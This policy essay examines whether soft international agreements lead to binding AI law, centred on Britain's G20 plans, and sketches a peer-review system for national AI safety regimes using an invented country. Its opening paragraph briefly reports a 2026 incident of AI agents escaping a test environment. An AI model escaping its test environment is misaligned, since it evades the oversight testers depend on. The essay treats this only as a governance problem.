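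A body that is drifting may miss deadlines without explaining why, repeat an aim in each statement without reporting progress, or send junior officials to meetings that ministers used to attend. A more precise measure of drift is the time between the first public incident involving a dangerous ability and the first agreed method for testing it. For AI agents that escape a test environment, the first public incident happened no later than July 2026, and there is still no agreed method.

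### Safeguards with a record

*Doing Business* published its methods and scores every year, but this didn't reveal the changes to China's data. Those changes dated from October 2017, and no one reported data irregularities internally until June 2020. To detect the changes, an outsider would have needed the earlier draft or the data behind each score, which the investigators recommended giving to researchers. Publication works better if it includes corrections as well as final scores. The British institute set an encouraging example when it published what went wrong in its own testing incident and what it had changed.

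Outside reviewers established what had happened in the World Bank case after insiders had failed to do so for years. They could draw on emails, building records and interviews. An outside expert who sees only a finished report can do little more than check whether it makes sense.

Staff also need protection from retaliation. Many of the World Bank employees feared it from Djankov, and those on short-term contracts worried most, since some could have lost the right to stay in the United States. The team didn't take its concerns to managers until Djankov had left. Examiners who depend on a review body for their next contract, or on the government under review for their next invitation, could also keep quiet about their concerns.

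The Human Rights Council draws lots for the three states that steer each country's Universal Periodic Review, although the reviewed state can ask to replace one of them. The lottery makes it harder for a government to choose its friends as examiners, but it doesn't stop those friends from speaking during the session.

Random selection could be more useful for choosing evidence. Suppose an institute produced 40 test results in a year, and its government mishandled four of them. Reviewers who followed up five results chosen at random would have about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four, and about a 70% chance if they followed up ten. If the government chose the results instead, the chance could be close to zero.

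Fixed questions also make it harder to favour a friend. ICAO's auditors work through the same list in every country, so they can't skip embarrassing subjects for an ally as governments can at the Human Rights Council. But a fixed list goes out of date, and a list of questions about chatbots would not have covered the agent incidents of 2026. The World Bank's unwritten rule would have dealt with both problems if someone had written it down: reviewers can update the questions between rounds, after telling every government, but not during a round.

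## Does soft coordination lead to binding law or delay it?

Governments can ignore even an honest review or a well-run network unless its standards become law. Parliaments sometimes pass those laws, but in other cases ministers sign a declaration and do nothing more. Britain is about to test whether international principles lead to law, because Burnham wants the G20 to agree on principles for AI before Parliament legislates.

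### Stepping stone or substitute

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2000) treats hardness as a matter of degree. An agreement is harder if its wording is more precise, if its obligations are more binding, and if it gives a third party, such as a court, more power to interpret and enforce it. Governments often prefer softer agreements because they are easier to reach and require giving up less sovereignty. Softer agreements also suit poorly understood subjects, since governments can see how a rule works before they bind themselves to it. A soft agreement can therefore lead to a hard one. But Abbott and Snidal thought soft law was often the better choice in itself, so an agreement that never hardens hasn't necessarily failed.

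The law professor Gregory Shaffer and the political scientist Mark Pollack doubt that soft law always helps hard law develop. In *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2010), they argue that the two can be "antagonists", because a state that dislikes a binding rule can promote a soft one that contradicts it. In *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (2010), they expect this mainly where powerful states disagree about who should gain. Their later examples include humanitarian intervention, whose supporters used declarations about a "responsibility to protect" against long-standing rules on the use of force. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) concluded that this made the most basic rules less clear.

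The G20's Carolina Principles could serve the same purpose in AI. They are not binding, but a government that objects to the EU's AI Office could quote the language favoring existing regulators over new AI bodies.

A soft agreement might also delay or prevent new law. Ministers who have signed a declaration can tell parliament that they have acted, and the pressure to legislate may fade. The argument that soft agreements substitute for law is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a government would otherwise have passed.

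### The treaty on bribery

The bribery convention is the best evidence for the stepping-stone view. In May 1994 OECD governments adopted a recommendation to take effective measures against the bribery of foreign officials. Criminal law was one option, along with tax, accounting and procurement rules. A working group then compared what members were doing. In 1996 governments agreed to reconsider letting companies deduct bribes from their taxable income, which several countries still allowed. In May 1997 they agreed to make bribing foreign officials a crime and to write a treaty by the end of the year. They signed it that December, about three and a half years after the first recommendation.

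Officials could write the treaty in a few months because the working group had already settled much of its content, including what the offence should cover. This is an example of the learning that Abbott and Snidal describe.

But the United States had banned foreign bribery in 1977, and its companies complained for years that European rivals could still pay for contracts. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an agreement with other OECD members. The Clinton administration pressed for one, and corruption scandals in Europe in the early 1990s made it harder for governments there to defend the practice. Transparency International, a campaign group founded in 1993, added to the pressure. The recommendation gave supporters of a treaty a process to work through, but it probably wouldn't have produced one without this outside pressure.

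In 1997 France and Germany wanted a treaty, while the United States wanted members to pass national laws quickly, based on a recommendation. American officials suspected that a treaty would take years to negotiate and ratify, so they saw the proposal for one as a delaying tactic. A deadline resolved the argument. Whether an agreement speeds up or delays national law seems to depend partly on whether it sets a deadline.

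### Why the OMC mostly stayed soft

The EU's Open Method of Coordination (OMC) produced little binding law in a quarter of a century, and few of the studies that Borrás and Radaelli collected credited it with supporting any. This is weak evidence that soft coordination delays binding law, because governments didn't want to give the EU more power over employment and social policy, and so there was little law to delay.

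*“Soft Law,” “Hard Law,” and European Integration* (Trubek, Cottrell and Nance, 2005) compares employment policy with fiscal policy, where the EU combines deficit limits with softer monitoring. Countries that share a currency have a strong reason to bind one another, since one government's borrowing can hurt the rest. High unemployment in one country does less damage to its neighbours.

The EU did adopt binding law on one neighbouring subject, minimum wages. Its 2022 directive came five years after EU leaders proclaimed a set of social rights that included fair wages. Ursula von der Leyen had made the directive a priority when she sought the Commission presidency in 2019, so her support had as much to do with it as the proclamation. Denmark challenged the directive, and in 2025 the Court of Justice struck out parts of it for going beyond the EU's powers.

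### After the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Each promised to define which risks it would consider intolerable, to publish a framework for staying below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below it.

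Rules with similar content followed quickly. The EU's code of practice appeared in July 2025, and California's governor signed S.B. 53 that September.

But both projects had started before Seoul. EU negotiators reached their political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, including the duties that the code spells out. California's first frontier AI bill, which the governor later vetoed, dates from February 2024. The second bill had other causes, including the expert report that the governor commissioned after the veto and the lack of a federal law. Congress came close to blocking it with a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025. The Seoul commitments may have made published frameworks easier to accept, but they can't explain why either place decided to legislate.

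The EU and California also differ in how they treat the companies' strongest promise, which is to stop if a model is too risky. Companies that sign the EU's code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide when, if ever, they would stop. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

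Britain and South Korea hosted the 2024 Seoul summit together and supported the same commitments. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act that December. In Britain, the Labour Party won the July election after promising in its manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it still hasn't introduced a bill. The shared commitments therefore can't have decided whether a country legislated. South Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years before the summit.

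In the bribery, EU and California cases, lawmakers had already passed or begun work on a law before the soft agreement was made. Britain is trying to start with soft agreement and legislate afterwards.

### Why Burnham wants principles first

Burnham made the main argument at the UN in September, comparing AI with the 2008 financial crisis. He said governments had responded to the crisis by agreeing on common principles through the G20 before putting them into effect at home, and called this "the kind of approach we need now" (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

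Parliament's Liaison Committee questioned Burnham on 30 November (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom, and that principles would help governments and developers because "then we are all talking the same language". Some people in the AI companies had also told the government that intervention was needed. Asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

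Britain also has a diplomatic reason to delay binding law. Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" between the EU, the United States and China, and planned to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach (Stanciuc (2026), *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Trump told the UN that America would not join a "globalist scheme" to control AI. A British law that mainly affected American companies could make it harder to reassure him.

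The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has questioned whether Britain needs a bill. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), Breese quotes him refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material generally risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, not a criminal conviction. Even an actual ban on developing these models in Britain would do little about models trained abroad and used there.

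The government hasn't ruled out a bill. In September Narayan told the business committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham also accepted that AI may be moving fast enough for governments to need safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

The 2008 comparison supports only part of the argument, because governments coordinated on problems that crossed borders but didn't wait to legislate on urgent ones at home. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that banks and other traders should settle standard derivatives through clearing houses, which guarantee both sides of a trade. The United States put this into law in 2010 and the EU in 2012, so a soft agreement did lead to binding rules. But Britain didn't wait for the G20 to deal with failing banks. The government introduced its Banking Bill in October 2008, a month before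 G20 leaders first met, and Parliament passed it in February 2009, before the London summit.

### The case for legislating now

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for immediate action in September, including a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI systems. It described AI that flags workers for discipline without good reason and cameras that recognise faces in public without consent. The committee also wanted developers to take more of the responsibility they now pass to the organisations using their systems.

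A G20 agreement on keeping frontier models under control would do little to address these problems, so waiting for one is a weak reason to delay this part of a bill. In its reply on 20 November, the government gave a different reason, that existing regulators should continue to handle these problems.

Three days earlier, ten organisations had written to Burnham to complain that the reply was late. In the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which Open Rights Group published, they also asked Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. If international agreement should come first, the government could ratify that convention without the G20, although the convention contains little about frontier models.

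The business committee objected to choosing between national law and international agreement. It recommended five approaches that would work together, including targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and a global convention. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use the G20 presidency to secure such a convention. On 30 November its chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He also asked whether the companies would go along with the four principles.

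More than 70 MPs and peers have urged Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The strongest objection may be how long legislation takes. The government announced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024, and Parliament still hadn't passed it 28 months later. An AI bill that started after the Manchester summit and took equally long would not become law before March 2030, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. Ministers can move much faster in an emergency. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass the law that let the government nationalise the bank Northern Rock. But a law written in three days would probably regulate frontier AI poorly, so there is reason to draft one before it is needed.

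Burnham's sequence makes some sense. Companies could respond to a demanding British law by launching late in Britain, and a common standard would weaken that threat because fewer large markets would lack similar rules. That is a reason to negotiate with other countries, but it doesn't require Parliament to wait for them. The American law against bribing foreign officials was twenty years old when other governments agreed to match it. The United States had far more power to persuade them than Britain has now, though a British law might still give ministers a tested text to offer the G20.

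### What to look for by the end of 2027

The summit is in November 2027, so it would be unfair to expect a new act by December. Ministers could publish a draft bill by then.

| What to check | Would support the stepping-stone view | Would support the substitute view |
|---|---|---|
| The Manchester text | It specifies who must share a model and how long before release | Companies give access "as appropriate" |
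| British legislation | A draft bill, with a date for introducing it | Another consultation, or no date |
| How ministers use the text | They cite it as a reason to legislate | They cite it as proof that a law is unnecessary |
| Other G20 members | Several propose laws in similar terms | They sign, and their laws stay as they were |

The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament that the UK government will publish its full G20 priorities after the Miami summit in December 2026. If those priorities include a timetable for national laws, the view that soft coordination is a stepping stone to binding law will look more plausible. A timetable would set a deadline, which the bribery negotiators had and the Paris Declaration lacks.

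A British bill wouldn't by itself prove that the G20 agreement worked. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. If a serious attack pushes ministers to legislate next spring, before the G20 has agreed on anything, the attack will be the main cause. Researchers could compare the bill with the drafts circulating in the G20. If its definitions and deadlines match those in the drafts, the negotiations probably shaped the content, even if the attack determined the timing.

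The G20 may also fail to agree. If Britain then legislated anyway, the year of talks would have delayed the bill somewhat but might have improved it. If ministers instead said that Britain couldn't act without an international agreement, they would in effect give the most reluctant G20 members a veto over British law.

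## How could a peer review of AI safety regimes be designed?

A few willing governments could start reviewing one another's AI safety regimes without waiting for the G20 to agree. They could copy much of the procedure from cybersecurity, measurement and chemical safety, where officials already examine how their foreign counterparts work.

### Reviewing national cybersecurity

The EU's NIS2 directive is a 2022 law on network security in critical sectors such as energy and health. Article 19 sets up voluntary peer reviews of national cybersecurity. The country under review chooses the topics from a list that includes incident reporting and the resources of its authorities. At least two other member states send experts, while the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, observe. The country can assess itself beforehand. The experts then visit, in person or online, and write a report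 with recommendations.

The rules give the reviewed government a lot of protection. It can object to particular experts if it gives good reasons, withhold classified information, and attach its comments to the report. It also decides whether to publish the report, and ENISA reports the results to the European Parliament only in aggregate. Other countries normally can't examine the same subjects again for two years.

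The first pilot took place in Cyprus, with experts from Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority hosted their first workshop on 29 and 30 October 2025 and described Cyprus as the "learner peer". The experts described the country's capabilities using an early version of ENISA's *National Capabilities Assessment Framework 2.0* (2026), which groups its indicators under capacity-building, cooperation, governance and regulation. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) concludes that peer reviews worked better as mutual learning than as formal evaluation.

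That conclusion rests on very little experience, and it doesn't cover a government that has something to hide. An AI review could copy the attached comments, which let a government answer criticism without deleting it. Copying the rule on publication would be a mistake, because a government with a bad report could keep it from the opposition and the press.

The EU also has a compulsory version for the national authorities that supervise cybersecurity certificates for products. ENISA's *The concept of Peer Reviews* schedules one review for each of 30 authorities between 2026 and 2030, and each authority helps to review at least two others. Two authorities carry out each review, so the work divides evenly. According to ENISA's *Planning of Peer Reviews for 2026*, Malta's authority helped to examine Germany's in May 2026, and examiners from Slovakia and Cyprus visited Malta in June. Each visit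 lasted two days. Under the EU's detailed rules, an authority can ask for a delay only in exceptional circumstances, such as an unexpected staff shortage.

Governments probably accepted compulsory reviews here because a certificate from one member state is valid in all the others, so a careless authority in one country can cause problems in all of them.

### Recognising each other's results

Measurement institutes, which keep national standards for quantities such as mass and electric current, faced a similar problem. In the 1980s many American regulators accepted only instruments whose calibration could be traced to the US institute, NIST. Henson (2015) explains in *The CIPM MRA* that this was slow and expensive for foreign manufacturers. Large trading countries negotiated recognition with NIST one by one, but smaller countries lacked the influence to do the same.

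In 1999 the directors of 38 national measurement institutes signed a common arrangement, which by 2015 covered institutes from 94 countries and economies. For others to recognise its certificates, an institute must take part in comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing and publish their results. It must also run a quality system that others have reviewed. Finally, it must declare what it can measure and how accurately, and experts from its own region and then from other regions check the claim.

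In a comparison, each institute states a result and a margin of error. Two results agree if the gap between them is no larger than the combined margin, which is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. The American and Singaporean maths scores in the Network's pilot were 6.5 points apart. If each institute had stated a margin of 2 points, the combined margin would have been √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so at least one of those margins would almost certainly have been too small. The Network could run such comparisons regularly and publish each institute's results.

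The arrangement has a useful penalty for doubtful claims: they disappear from the public database until the institute fixes the problem. This hurts the institute because companies rely on the entries. Henson reports that one Korean manufacturer saved $16 million on oil platforms for Russia because the Russian institute accepted Korean calibration. The arrangement doesn't bind governments, but regulators and laboratories use it.

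Under a binding 1981 decision by the OECD's members, a government must accept chemical safety data from another member if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality rules. Seven countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined this system. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* estimates that testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million and that the system's net benefit is more than €300 million a year.

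Each country's inspectors check its own laboratories, so other governments have to trust those inspectors. Every ten years a team of inspectors from other countries visits and evaluates the national inspection programme. A working party of all the members discusses the team's findings and agrees on the conclusions.

According to the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, members that haven't passed an evaluation, such as Chile, Colombia and Iceland, must accept data from countries that have, but those countries needn't accept theirs. This makes it harder for a laboratory in Iceland to sell its tests abroad, though nobody fines Iceland or puts it on a list like FATF's. Governments in this system accept one another's data, but each still decides whether to allow a chemical.

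### Proposals for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a much stronger system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, against minimum standards of oversight. Certified countries could refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised hardware to them.

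*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that an International AI Agency, growing out of the Network, would monitor national regimes, and that a state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because few companies can make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

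This would give the review a penalty large enough to matter in the strictness game. But the United States controls much of the chip supply, so it could threaten others without facing the same threat. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if it didn't.

Other proposals would strengthen the Network without certifying anyone. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposes dividing it into tiers. Countries with established institutes would vote and lead working groups. Countries whose work is just starting would join the groups without a vote, and companies could only observe. A secretariat would have a few permanent staff, probably British and American, and some rotating staff. The plan would stop the least prepared country from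 slowing down the others, but giving two countries permanent staff would make it harder to review those two.

*Safer together*, an essay by the think tank The Future Society, compares three kinds of secretariat. A secretariat that rotated between countries could change priorities with each host. A permanent office in one country might favour that country. A secretariat hosted by a body such as the OECD would be more neutral but slower. For peer review, neutrality seems worth some delay, and the OECD's staff already know how to run reviews.

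*Safer together* also proposes mutual recognition, so that one institute's testing of a model would be credible to the others. This would save work, but if governments recognised safety verdicts as well as test results, a company could take its model to the most lenient institute. The chemical rules avoid this by covering only data. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes a similar division for AI, in which countries would measure safety on the same scale and each choose the level of safety it requires.

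### A review of an invented country

Suppose Lorvia, an invented country of 15 million people, has no frontier developer and no law on frontier models. Its AI safety institute has 30 staff, belongs to the Network and can test only the models that companies agree to share. Lorvia and five other countries have agreed to review one another, and Lorvia's review comes first.

The six governments begin by agreeing on which models the review covers. National definitions would be little help, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself. The governments therefore publish a list of models and update it every three months. Agreeing on subjects to review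 is easier, because almost all the jurisdictions in the study address the same four functions in similar terms.

They then accept this standard in writing.

| Subject | What the government should achieve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The institute gets each listed model ten working days before release | Dates of access and release |
| Methods | Tests follow the Network's July 2026 guidance | Full logs of ten tests, which the examiners pick at random |
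| Response | A named official decides what to do about each serious finding and records why | The file on every serious finding |
| Incidents | Authorities know about serious incidents before the press reports them | Government files, press reports and other countries' records |
| Independence | Ministers don't change or delay the institute's reports | Drafts, final versions and emails about them |

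Each subject gets two marks from 0 to 3, one for rules and one for practice, because the two often differ. The mark for rules is 0 if nothing is in writing, 1 for a policy or promise, 2 for a legal duty and 3 for a legal duty with a penalty. The mark for practice depends on how often the government met the standard in the past year: never (0), in fewer than half of cases (1), in at least half (2), or in at least nine-tenths (3). The marks are not added together, so there is no overall rank to lobby over.

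In a hypothetical review of Lorvia, an invented country, a secretariat at the OECD picks four examiners from other countries. Two have tested frontier models, one has worked for a regulator and one has investigated accidents. They read Lorvia's evidence for four weeks and spend a week in the capital, where they interview companies and critics without officials present. The government has two weeks to correct factual errors in the draft. The secretariat publishes the report in the twelfth week, with the government's comments attached. A year later, two of the examiners ask for the same evidence again.

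| Subject | Mark for rules | Practice at first review | Practice a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1 | 1 (3 of 12 models) | 1 (4 of 14 models) |
| Methods | 1 | 3 (9 of 10 tests) | 3 (10 of 10 tests) |
| Response | 0, then 1 | 1 (2 of 6 findings) | 3 (5 of 5 findings) |
| Incidents | 0, then 1 | 1 (2 of 8 incidents) | 2 (6 of 10 incidents) |
| Independence | 1 | 2 (4 of 6 reports) | 2 (5 of 7 reports) |

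The first report assigns each recommendation to one office and sets a deadline. The prime minister's office has three months to name the official who decides about serious findings. The interior ministry has six months to set up an incident form and agree with other countries on how to pass on warnings. The digital ministry has a year to introduce a bill that would make access a condition of selling a listed model in Lorvia.

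Lorvia does the first two but not the third. Its institute had found serious faults in six models, and for four of them nobody in government recorded a decision, because it was nobody's job. Fixing this cost almost nothing, and the minister didn't want to explain a second bad mark. A review like this would probably have the most effect on matters that a government controls but has neglected.

The counts are small, so they need to appear next to the marks. If nothing had changed, luck would produce an improvement at least this large about 5% of the time for responses and about 16% of the time for incidents. The better mark for incidents is therefore weak evidence of real change by itself.

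The review hardly changes access to models. Lorvia's ministers can fairly reply that foreign companies decide what to share, and that a company could respond to the bill by launching late in a market of 15 million people. The report can still help by naming which companies gave access and which refused. If six reports showed that the same developer gave its models to a large country and refused five smaller ones, the five could ask for access together. They could also agree to share test results, and to accept another reviewed institute's test as meeting the standard if the results arrived before release.

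The review would miss some dangers whatever Lorvia did, so Lorvia could get a 3 for methods and still approve a dangerous model. The examiners would learn nothing about models that companies use only internally, or about faults that no institute knows how to find.

### Secrets and examiners

An institute whose tests reveal a new way to make a model help with a biological weapon can't share it with foreign reviewers. Adan and colleagues would limit work on such tests to institutes whose countries already share intelligence. The NIS2 rules let governments withhold anything that touches national security, and a similar rule in an AI review could cover most of the serious findings.

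But to judge a government's response, examiners need to know only when the institute found the attack, how serious it was, whom the institute told and what that person did, not how the attack works. An institute could hand over this record with the technical details removed. Security-cleared examiners from an allied country could then compare a random sample of the summaries with the full files and state publicly whether they were fair. The report should also give the number of findings the government withheld altogether, so that readers could see if it grew.

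This would work less well for countries without close allies in the review, and it relies on allies to be candid about one another. Companies might also share less with an institute if they expected foreigners to read the files.

Finding examiners may be harder than paying for them. Reviewing ten countries every year, with four examiners spending four weeks on each, would take 160 person-weeks, or fewer than four full-time jobs. But few people know how to test frontier models, and most of them work for companies or a handful of institutes. Henson reports that in the measurement arrangement, a few leading institutes did a disproportionate share of the work of running comparisons and checking claims, and that their directors had expected this work to ease after the early years.

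In Lorvia only two of the four examiners need that expertise, because the questions about incidents and decisions suit auditors and accident investigators. The governments could also require every reviewed country to supply examiners, as the EU does for certification authorities. The OECD's working party on laboratory inspections has trained new evaluators and written guidance for people who join visits as observers, according to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* (2023). An AI review could train examiners the same way, since an observer on one visit could be an examiner on the next.

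The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit auditors of American AI companies and assign them, so that no company chooses its own. Peer review could use the same method, with the secretariat assigning examiners from an accredited list.

### Missing countries and a missing standard

The United States and China would probably not join at first. The chemical system has worked without China as a member, and the measurement arrangement began with 38 countries. A review of AI regimes could also begin without the largest countries, but the loss would be greater, because the examiners could find out how Lorvia's government handled a bad result but not why Washington had kept a model from Lorvia's institute.

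The United States lets foreign inspectors examine its agencies when its companies benefit. In 2022 a team evaluated the Environmental Protection Agency's laboratory inspections for the chemical system. American chemical companies gain because other countries then have to accept their data. Recognition would spare AI companies a test only where the law requires one, and British law does not. In the EU, companies that signed the code of practice have often agreed to outside evaluation. If the AI Office accepted results from the American institute on condition that the institute passed a review, American companies would have a reason to ask the US government to take part.

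China has less reason to join, because its companies sell fewer models under the code. Adan and colleagues suggest admitting Chinese university centres or individual researchers to the Network as associates or observers. That could improve testing on both sides, but it would reveal little about how the Chinese government responds to a dangerous model.

The gap in the standard is harder to close. If the British institute's directors are right about the state of the science, no one knows what evidence would prove that a country keeps advanced AI under control, so examiners can't grade a country on whether it does.

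Examiners can grade how the government deals with this ignorance. It could state in advance which test results would make it ask a company to delay a model, and examiners could check whether it kept its word. Governments would set different limits, and Adan and colleagues thought the acceptable level of risk should stay outside the Network because it is a question of values. A lax government would then find it easier to pass the review. Publishing the limits side by side would at least let voters and other governments see which were loosest, and the six governments could try to agree on a minimum after a few rounds.

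### Reviews and new models

Reviews of governments are slow compared with AI development. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026 and had Mythos 5.1 by September. At that rate, several versions would appear between reviews.

| Review | Time between reviews | New versions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 cybersecurity reviews | At least 2 years for the same subject | About 5 |
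| OECD aid reviews | About 4 years | About 10 |
| EU certification authorities | 5 years | 12 |
| Chemical inspection programmes, FATF evaluations | About 10 years | 24 |

Preparing a peer review report can take as long as producing a new version of an AI model. An aid review takes about six months, and an AI safety review that took as long would describe tests of models that companies had already replaced. GPT-5 had not been released when Belfield wrote in September 2024, and by November 2026 the British institute was testing GPT-6.2.

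A yearly cycle would still miss a version or two, but who has the power to delay a release, if anyone, may stay the same for years. Testing methods can become outdated in months.

Measurement institutes review each other's quality systems every five years, and each institute also reports annually on anything that could affect its published claims. The *Guidelines for the monitoring and reporting of the operation of quality systems* mention the departure of key staff, lost equipment and poor results in comparisons. AI safety institutes could similarly publish figures every three months on their access to models and the number of serious findings still awaiting a decision. Examiners would visit once a year, or sooner if the figures suddenly got worse.

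The Network could update its guidance on methods without waiting for a review. If it took two years to agree on how to test a new kind of agent, even quarterly figures would come from tests of the wrong thing.
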